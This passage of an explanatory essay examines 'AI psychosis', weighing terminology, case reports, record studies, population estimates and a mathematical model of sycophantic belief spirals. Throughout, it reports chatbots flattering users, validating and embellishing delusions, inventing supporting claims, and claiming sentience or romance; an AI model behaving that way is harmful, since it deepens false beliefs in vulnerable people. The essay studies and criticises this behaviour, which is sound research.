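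In *From chatbots to astral intelligences*, Treasure (2025) collected AI-related spiritual beliefs that she judged free of the paranoia, delusions and disorganised speech associated with psychosis. One example is the Order of the Vermillion Star, a group founded on Substack in 2024 that centres on worshipping Leilan, a goddess who emerged from odd outputs of the language model GPT-3. The group's website calls the project "visionary fiction" but also insists that the experiences behind it are real. Treasure admits she can't tell how serious the devotion is. People who can call their goddess fiction have kept a distance from the belief that a fixed delusion would not allow.

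Her interview with a man she calls William is harder to classify. He took YouTube's recommendations and his phone's malfunctions as signs from a higher power. When he saw an advertisement for a holiday destination and his employer refused him unpaid leave, he quit his job and went. Nothing spiritually significant happened there, and he came home confused and began looking for more signs. Finding personal messages in chance events is a familiar theme of delusions, but spiritual influencers also teach people to do it. One video in Treasure's article is titled "God wanted you to see this video". William had learned a common idea and made a large sacrifice for it, as religious converts sometimes do. Treasure's material shows that such beliefs can look quite unlike psychosis, but she met him in a café and did not examine him clinically, so it cannot rule out illness in any one person.

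On the available evidence, "psychosis" is the wrong word for most of the spiral believers, whose ideas circulate within a group. Klee told KQED about a similar community on a pseudoscience website about teleporting the mind, where users have begun to describe chatbots as companions with whom humanity will one day merge spiritually.

The exclusion for shared beliefs has limits, though. Nielsen and Osler contrast cults and conspiracy groups, which have real members, with a person alone with a chatbot, where the only agreement comes from software that tends to affirm whatever the user writes. A spiral believer may reach the belief alone and find the group afterwards. Many of the posts drew little response, so some members may have had less company than they thought. A Buddhist chaplain complained to Klee that such epiphanies remove people from the communal side of religion. Membership doesn't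 prevent illness either, and a group that welcomes every revelation may be slow to notice that a member has stopped sleeping.

### Cause and responsibility

Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, object to the other half of the name, "AI". In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* (autumn 2026), Karthik Sarma says that "AI psychosis" implies AI is directly causing the illness, which may not be true. He prefers "AI-associated psychosis", the term that he, Joe Pierre and others used in the title of their case report on a patient who believed she could reach her dead brother. Sarma has a patient with bipolar disorder who takes a lot of showers when manic. The showers are an early sign of the mania and do not cause it, and heavy chatbot use might be a similar sign.

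The American Psychological Association made almost the opposite choice that September. Its magazine put "AI psychosis" in quotation marks in the headline, and the summary referred to "AI-induced psychological harm", which avoids the word "psychosis" but still names AI as the cause. Tong and colleagues keep both. They chose "AI-induced psychosis" for its "greater etiological precision", meaning precision about causes, and then explained that they do not mean "induced" causally, though nearly all readers will take it that way. Nielsen and Osler compare the
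label to diagnosing "job loss psychosis", as if one event could explain the illness.

Another proposed term, "technological folie à deux", borrows an old name for a delusion that one person passes to another. It puts the chatbot in the place of the person who was ill first, although software can't be psychotic. The term also leaves out the company that trained the chatbot.

Nielsen and Osler think the name is mistaken but would keep it, mainly to help hold developers responsible. They argue that while regulation is weak, an alarming term can put pressure on developers. They concede that the pressure may not last, since OpenAI made ChatGPT less agreeable after a public outcry but restored some of its friendliness within weeks because users complained. The word "associated" is easier for a company to accept because it leaves open that the user was already ill. But Sarma allows that a chatbot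 might make an episode worse or bring it on earlier, and a developer could be responsible for that without having caused the illness.

John Torous, a Boston psychiatrist, would rather classify cases by what the chatbot did. In the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026), he complains that people now apply the label to any case involving AI, which makes it harder to notice those for whom AI-induced psychosis may be real. He and his co-authors distinguish between a chatbot that triggers symptoms in someone with no history of psychosis (a catalyst), one that worsens an existing illness (an amplifier), one that encourages risky acts through a developing story (a co-author), and one that is simply the object of the delusion. Someone who is developing schizophrenia and decides that a chatbot has supernatural powers would probably fall ill without it. Someone who has been managing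 an illness well until a chatbot romance keeps him up all night might otherwise have stayed well. The term "AI psychosis" covers both people, though the developer bears much more responsibility for the second.

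## Do chatbots cause delusions or amplify them?

Placing a patient in one of Torous's categories requires judging what would have happened without the chatbot, which nobody can observe. He told the Harvard Gazette that a chatbot certainly could set off psychosis in someone with no history of it, but that this is "very hard to prove, especially just from media reports." People arguing over whether chatbots "cause" delusions also often have different claims in mind, which makes the dispute harder to settle.

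The strongest claim is that chatbots cause delusions in people with no predisposition to psychosis. To support it, researchers would need to examine people before they became heavy users, rule out family history, earlier illness, drugs and sleep loss, and then find that they became delusional more often than similar people who did not use chatbots. A weaker claim is that chatbots trigger a first episode in people who are already predisposed. Testing this means comparing predisposed people who use chatbots heavily with those who don't. If chatbots only hasten an illness that would have developed anyway, the heavy users would fall ill younger, but the same proportion of each group would fall ill over a lifetime.

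Whether chatbots worsen existing delusions is easier to test, because doctors already know the patients. If they do, patients should become more convinced of their delusions when the chatbot agrees with them, and less convinced when it challenges them or when they stop using it. Chatbots may instead supply only the subject matter, in which case the number of deluded people would stay the same, but more of them would have delusions about AI and fewer about radio waves or the secret police. All four claims could be true of different people.

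### Old delusions and new machines

Sceptics tend to think that chatbots supply only the subject matter of delusions. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, point out that people with psychosis have long worked books, films, music and new technologies into their delusions. Nielsen and Osler call this "old wine in new bottles", a phrase from an older paper. The Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), which republishes an investigation by *The Observer*, gives a medieval example. Charles VI of France believed that he was made of glass and had iron rods sewn into his clothes so that he would not break. Over the next two centuries, as Venetian glassmakers learned to make clear glass, many other Europeans came to believe the same of themselves, but nobody concludes from this that glass causes psychosis.

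The usual reply is that chatbots, unlike glass, respond to the person using them. Tom Pollak, a psychiatrist at King's College London, told *The Observer* that "for the first time the delusions are now happening with the machines." Carlbring and Andersson accept part of this, naming sycophancy as a reason chatbots may reinforce psychotic thinking. They mostly dispute that the danger is new. Pollak's reply is a good reason to expect chatbots to worsen delusions more than glass or television did, but it doesn't show that more people become deluded in the first place.

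### Half a million users a week

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is the best-known figure in the debate. In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu cites it alongside the chief executive's figure of 800 million weekly users. Multiplying the two gives about 560,000 people.

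A population that large would include many people with psychosis even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies from many countries and estimated roughly 27 new cases per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, more than 200,000 of 800 million people would develop psychosis for the first time each year, or about 4,000 a week. If each episode lasted three months, over 50,000 people would be in a first episode at any one time. The total would also include everyone with a long-standing psychotic illness or with mania, which OpenAI also counted.

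The estimate may also include false alarms. OpenAI explained in a footnote that when a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those errors would account for 400,000 of the 560,000. A member of the company's wellbeing council told *The Observer* that the council does not know how OpenAI arrived at the estimate.

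The figure is therefore compatible with either no effect or a large one. OpenAI could learn more by checking whether the percentage rose or fell when it changed the model.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, tried to estimate the rate of AI psychosis by surveying his readers in 2025 for *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. He didn't tell them the topic beforehand, and 4,156 replied. He asked whether they or anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis, counting family, co-workers and their 100 closest friends. He assumed that each reader's answer covered about 150 people, which made 623,400 in total. The survey found 77 cases, or about one in 8,000, which Alexander rounded to a yearly rate of one in 10,000. As a check, he also asked how many people close to them were called Michael or had an identical twin, and the answers were close to the true rates.

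Sixty-six of the descriptions were clear enough to sort, and six of those did not sound like psychosis. Of the other 60 people, 19 had a psychotic illness before they used AI and 19 had a major risk factor, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories. Another 16 had picked up strange ideas but otherwise carried on much as before. The remaining six had no known risk factor and seemed fully psychotic. Alexander used these six for his strict estimate of one in 100,000 people a year.

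He offered these numbers as order-of-magnitude estimates, and they are not much more precise than that. People often don't know a friend's psychiatric history, so some of the six probably had risk factors that the reader had never heard about. The strict estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out 19 people who were already ill and may have become much worse because of a chatbot. If it is roughly right, it explains why the question is so hard to settle. One extra case per 100,000 would raise the ordinary rate of new psychosis by about 4%, which few hospitals would notice, but among 800 million people it would mean 8,000 cases a year.

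### Undiagnosed and predisposed

Klee told KQED that these things happen to people with no diagnosis. That is true of many of his interviewees' partners, but the lack of a diagnosis doesn't show that they had no predisposition. Jon Ganz had no diagnosis, according to his wife, but he had probably been through something like a manic episode months before he opened Gemini.

*The Observer*'s main subject, a 51-year-old English sign-maker called Jim, is another example. He became convinced that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, was alive, and in April 2025 doctors detained him in a psychiatric unit. He had never been psychotic or manic before, and his doctors now attribute the episode to his long conversations with Grok. But he had started smoking cannabis at 13, had briefly been addicted to heroin in his twenties and had diagnoses of ADHD and post-traumatic stress disorder.

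Sceptics can push this argument too far. Poor sleep or a relative with odd behaviour could be cited as a sign of predisposition in almost anyone. If a psychotic episode itself also counts as proof, no case could ever show that a chatbot affected someone without a predisposition. Hudon and Stip use the stress-vulnerability model, in which outside stress acts on an existing predisposition, and treat the chatbot as a new source of stress. If vulnerability is a matter of degree, there may be no clearly invulnerable group to test, and it is more useful to ask how vulnerable someone must be for a chatbot to affect them.

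### What doctors have found

Several things could have caused the delusion in Pierre and colleagues' case report, in which a woman thought she could reach her dead brother through ChatGPT. She had depression, anxiety and ADHD, but no history of psychosis or mania. She was taking a prescription stimulant and badly short of sleep after being on call when she first used GPT-4o. She raised the idea that her brother, a software engineer, had left behind an AI version of himself, and she encouraged the chatbot to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned that it could not replace him, but it also produced a list of traces of him online and claimed that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. She was in hospital within hours of the message that gave the case report its title, and recovered there in a week on an antipsychotic.

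Three months later she relapsed. Her illness had gone and returned with her chatbot use, but so had the other suspected causes, so their effects can't be separated. The hospital had stopped her stimulant and given her medicine to help her sleep. By the time of the relapse, her outpatient psychiatrist had taken her off the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she had slept badly while travelling. She was also using GPT-5 by then, which she found "much harder to manipulate", so GPT-4o's sycophancy can't be the whole explanation.

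*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard and Munkholm, 2026) describes a case that comes closer to supporting the boldest claim, that chatbots can cause delusions. A Danish man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis, and then for advice about himself. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania. He believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from the American tariffs of April 2025. ChatGPT's responses consistently supported these beliefs. Doctors found no drug use or physical illness. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

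This is the strongest case for a chatbot producing delusions in someone with no predisposition. But it involves only one man, and bipolar disorder often first appears in early adulthood, sometimes in people with no known family history of it. Some of his intense use could also have been an early sign of mania, like the showers that Sarma's patient takes. We can't tell from a case report whether ChatGPT made him manic or he was already becoming manic and had found something he could talk to at any hour.

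Østergaard's team also looked through the notes of 53,974 patients who had contact with psychiatric services in central Denmark between September 2022 and June 2025. They searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two assessors judged that the notes on 38 of these patients were compatible with harm from chatbot use. The most common problem was delusions, which affected 11 patients. The notes also described 32 patients using chatbots in seemingly constructive ways, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

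Staff had not routinely asked about chatbots, so 38 in 54,000 is not a rate of harm. Østergaard told Aarhus University that the study had found only "the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but patients who used a chatbot with no ill effect are even less likely to appear in the notes. The university also reported that mentions of harmful use rose over time. Østergaard thought this was partly because staff had become more aware of the technology.

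*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study so far. It searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States between December 2022 and April 2026. Of these, 73 had a diagnosed psychotic disorder and notes that mentioned AI. Chatbot use appeared to have worsened the psychosis in 28 of them. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, as one would expect if AI sometimes supplies only the subject matter. The remaining 17 had used chatbots for ordinary things such as recipes.

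Seventeen of the 28 patients with chatbot-worsened psychosis (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of those with delusions about AI alone and 18% of the ordinary users. The 61% figure doesn't show that chatbots made these patients ill, because a first episode can build up over months before a doctor sees it. Bergson and colleagues also sorted the cases by Torous's categories and found only three in which the chatbot seemed to have set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person. In 18, it had amplified symptoms that were already there. Twenty-five of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication before, and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital.

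Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in early psychosis are "hungry for answers" because what is happening to them is confusing (*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, 2026). If she is right, the need for meaning that Westgate described to Klee is most urgent in people with the predisposition Sharadin had in mind.

The Vanderbilt numbers have other possible explanations. Doctors probably ask a new patient more questions than one they have treated for years, and the patients with chatbot-worsened psychosis were younger than those who only had delusions about AI. Bergson and colleagues note that 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but that period makes up more than half of the study, and chatbot use and doctors' awareness of it both grew over that time. They also compare their overall figure of 0.013%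 with OpenAI's 0.07%, which is hard to do because theirs is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years and OpenAI's is a share of users whom software flagged in a single week.

Neither the case reports nor the record searches can isolate a cause, because neither shows how the same people, or similar ones, would have fared without a chatbot. The patients chose to use one, often while they were losing sleep, taking drugs or becoming ill. In the case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors concluded that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the main cause. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review from August 2026, holds that the available evidence can't establish even that chatbots make psychosis worse. The review is right about the lack of proof, but it seems unlikely that constant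 agreement has no effect on somebody who is already deluded. The best argument for an effect comes from how the conversations work.

### How agreement could build a delusion

*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that most researchers have in mind. It begins, like several of Morrin's cases, with everyday tasks that lead to personal or philosophical talk. Once the user trusts the chatbot, he mentions an unusual idea that he might have kept from his friends. The chatbot agrees and adds plausible details, some of them invented. He returns with more conviction, gets more agreement and spends less time with people who would object. Tiredness makes the idea harder to examine. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider it equally plausible that the illness comes first and drives the heavy use, which then makes the illness worse.

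Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, turned part of this loop into a mathematical model. Their simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning that she adjusts her confidence exactly as probability theory requires. She is trying to decide between two possibilities, for instance that vaccines are safe (which is true in the model) or dangerous, and starts at 50% for each. Every round has four steps:

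1. She states an opinion, choosing each view as often as her current confidence in it would suggest.
2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence at random.
3. With probability π, it gives the reply that best supports what she has just said, true or not. Otherwise, it reports one of the two pieces honestly.
4. She updates her belief, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

Each piece of evidence is one and a half times as likely to appear if the view it favours is true (a probability of 3/5 against 2/5), so one reply favouring the false view raises her confidence in it from 50% to 60%. That makes her more likely to state the view in the next round, and a sycophantic reply then raises her confidence to 69%. Once she has received twelve more replies for the false view than against it, she is over 99% sure of it, which Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral.

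They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π. With an impartial chatbot, such spirals almost never happened. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users became certain of the falsehood, and even π = 0.1 made a measurable difference. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, did less damage.

Two obvious remedies only partly helped. A chatbot limited to true evidence could still select evidence that agreed with the user, and spirals remained more common than with an impartial chatbot. Users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic recognized the flattery when it happened most of the time, but moderate flattery still misled some of them. Combining the remedies did not eliminate the problem either, because selective evidence is harder to detect than invented evidence.

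The model shows that a sycophantic chatbot can make someone confident of something false even if they have no mental illness, but it does not quite show that a healthy person can acquire a delusion this way. A user who begins at 50% already has serious doubts about vaccines. One who thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that she is a prophet will almost always say that she isn't, and the chatbot will agree with that too. So the model explains how an idea grows once somebody takes it seriously, but not where it came from. Unlike a person with a fixed delusion, the simulated user would also change her mind given enough reliable evidence, as Hull's patient did when Gemini reviewed his mathematics.

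Alexander suggests that a cycle of excitement and lost sleep might carry someone from one state to the other. Believing that you are the Messiah is exciting, excitement keeps you awake, and lack of sleep makes strange ideas more convincing. In a person prone to mania, a chatbot might start this cycle, which could then continue without the chatbot.

### The chat logs

Moore, Anthis and colleagues looked for the loop in real conversations in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026). They collected logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, containing 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. After reading samples, they defined 28 kinds of message, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot presenting itself as sentient, and had a language model label all the messages.

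More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic by the study's criteria, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or his ideas. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after romantic messages. One participant began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

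The feedback loop predicts these patterns, but the study has no comparison group. Its criteria for sycophancy include summarising what the user has just said, which chatbots do in ordinary conversations, and nobody knows how often the other messages occur in the logs of heavy users who stay well. Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusion and had no official diagnoses for the rest. Many of the participants came through the Human Line Project, and some had already appeared in the press, so the study is not independent of the journalism. The language model's labels were only moderately reliable, matching the majority of human raters on 78% of a test sample. Moore was careful when he spoke to Dupré (2026) for *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, saying that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" these spirals.

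Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher at the City University of New York, tested different chatbots with the same simulated user, who became steadily more delusional, *The Observer* reported. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro validated the delusions and sometimes elaborated on them, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 became safer as the conversation went on. Developers can therefore make chatbots less likely to agree with a deluded user, but because the user was simulated, the experiment doesn't measure how many real people this would keep from becoming ill.

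Changes to real products might help show whether chatbots cause delusions or amplify them. Pollak regards the sycophantic version of GPT-4o as the clearest evidence yet that companies can shape what their users believe. *The Observer* reported, without giving figures, that the most extreme effects seemed to ease after OpenAI changed the model. Researchers could count first admissions for psychosis before and after such a change and compare heavy users with other people of the same age. But if Alexander's strict estimate is anywhere near right, they would need the records of many millions of people to see a difference.
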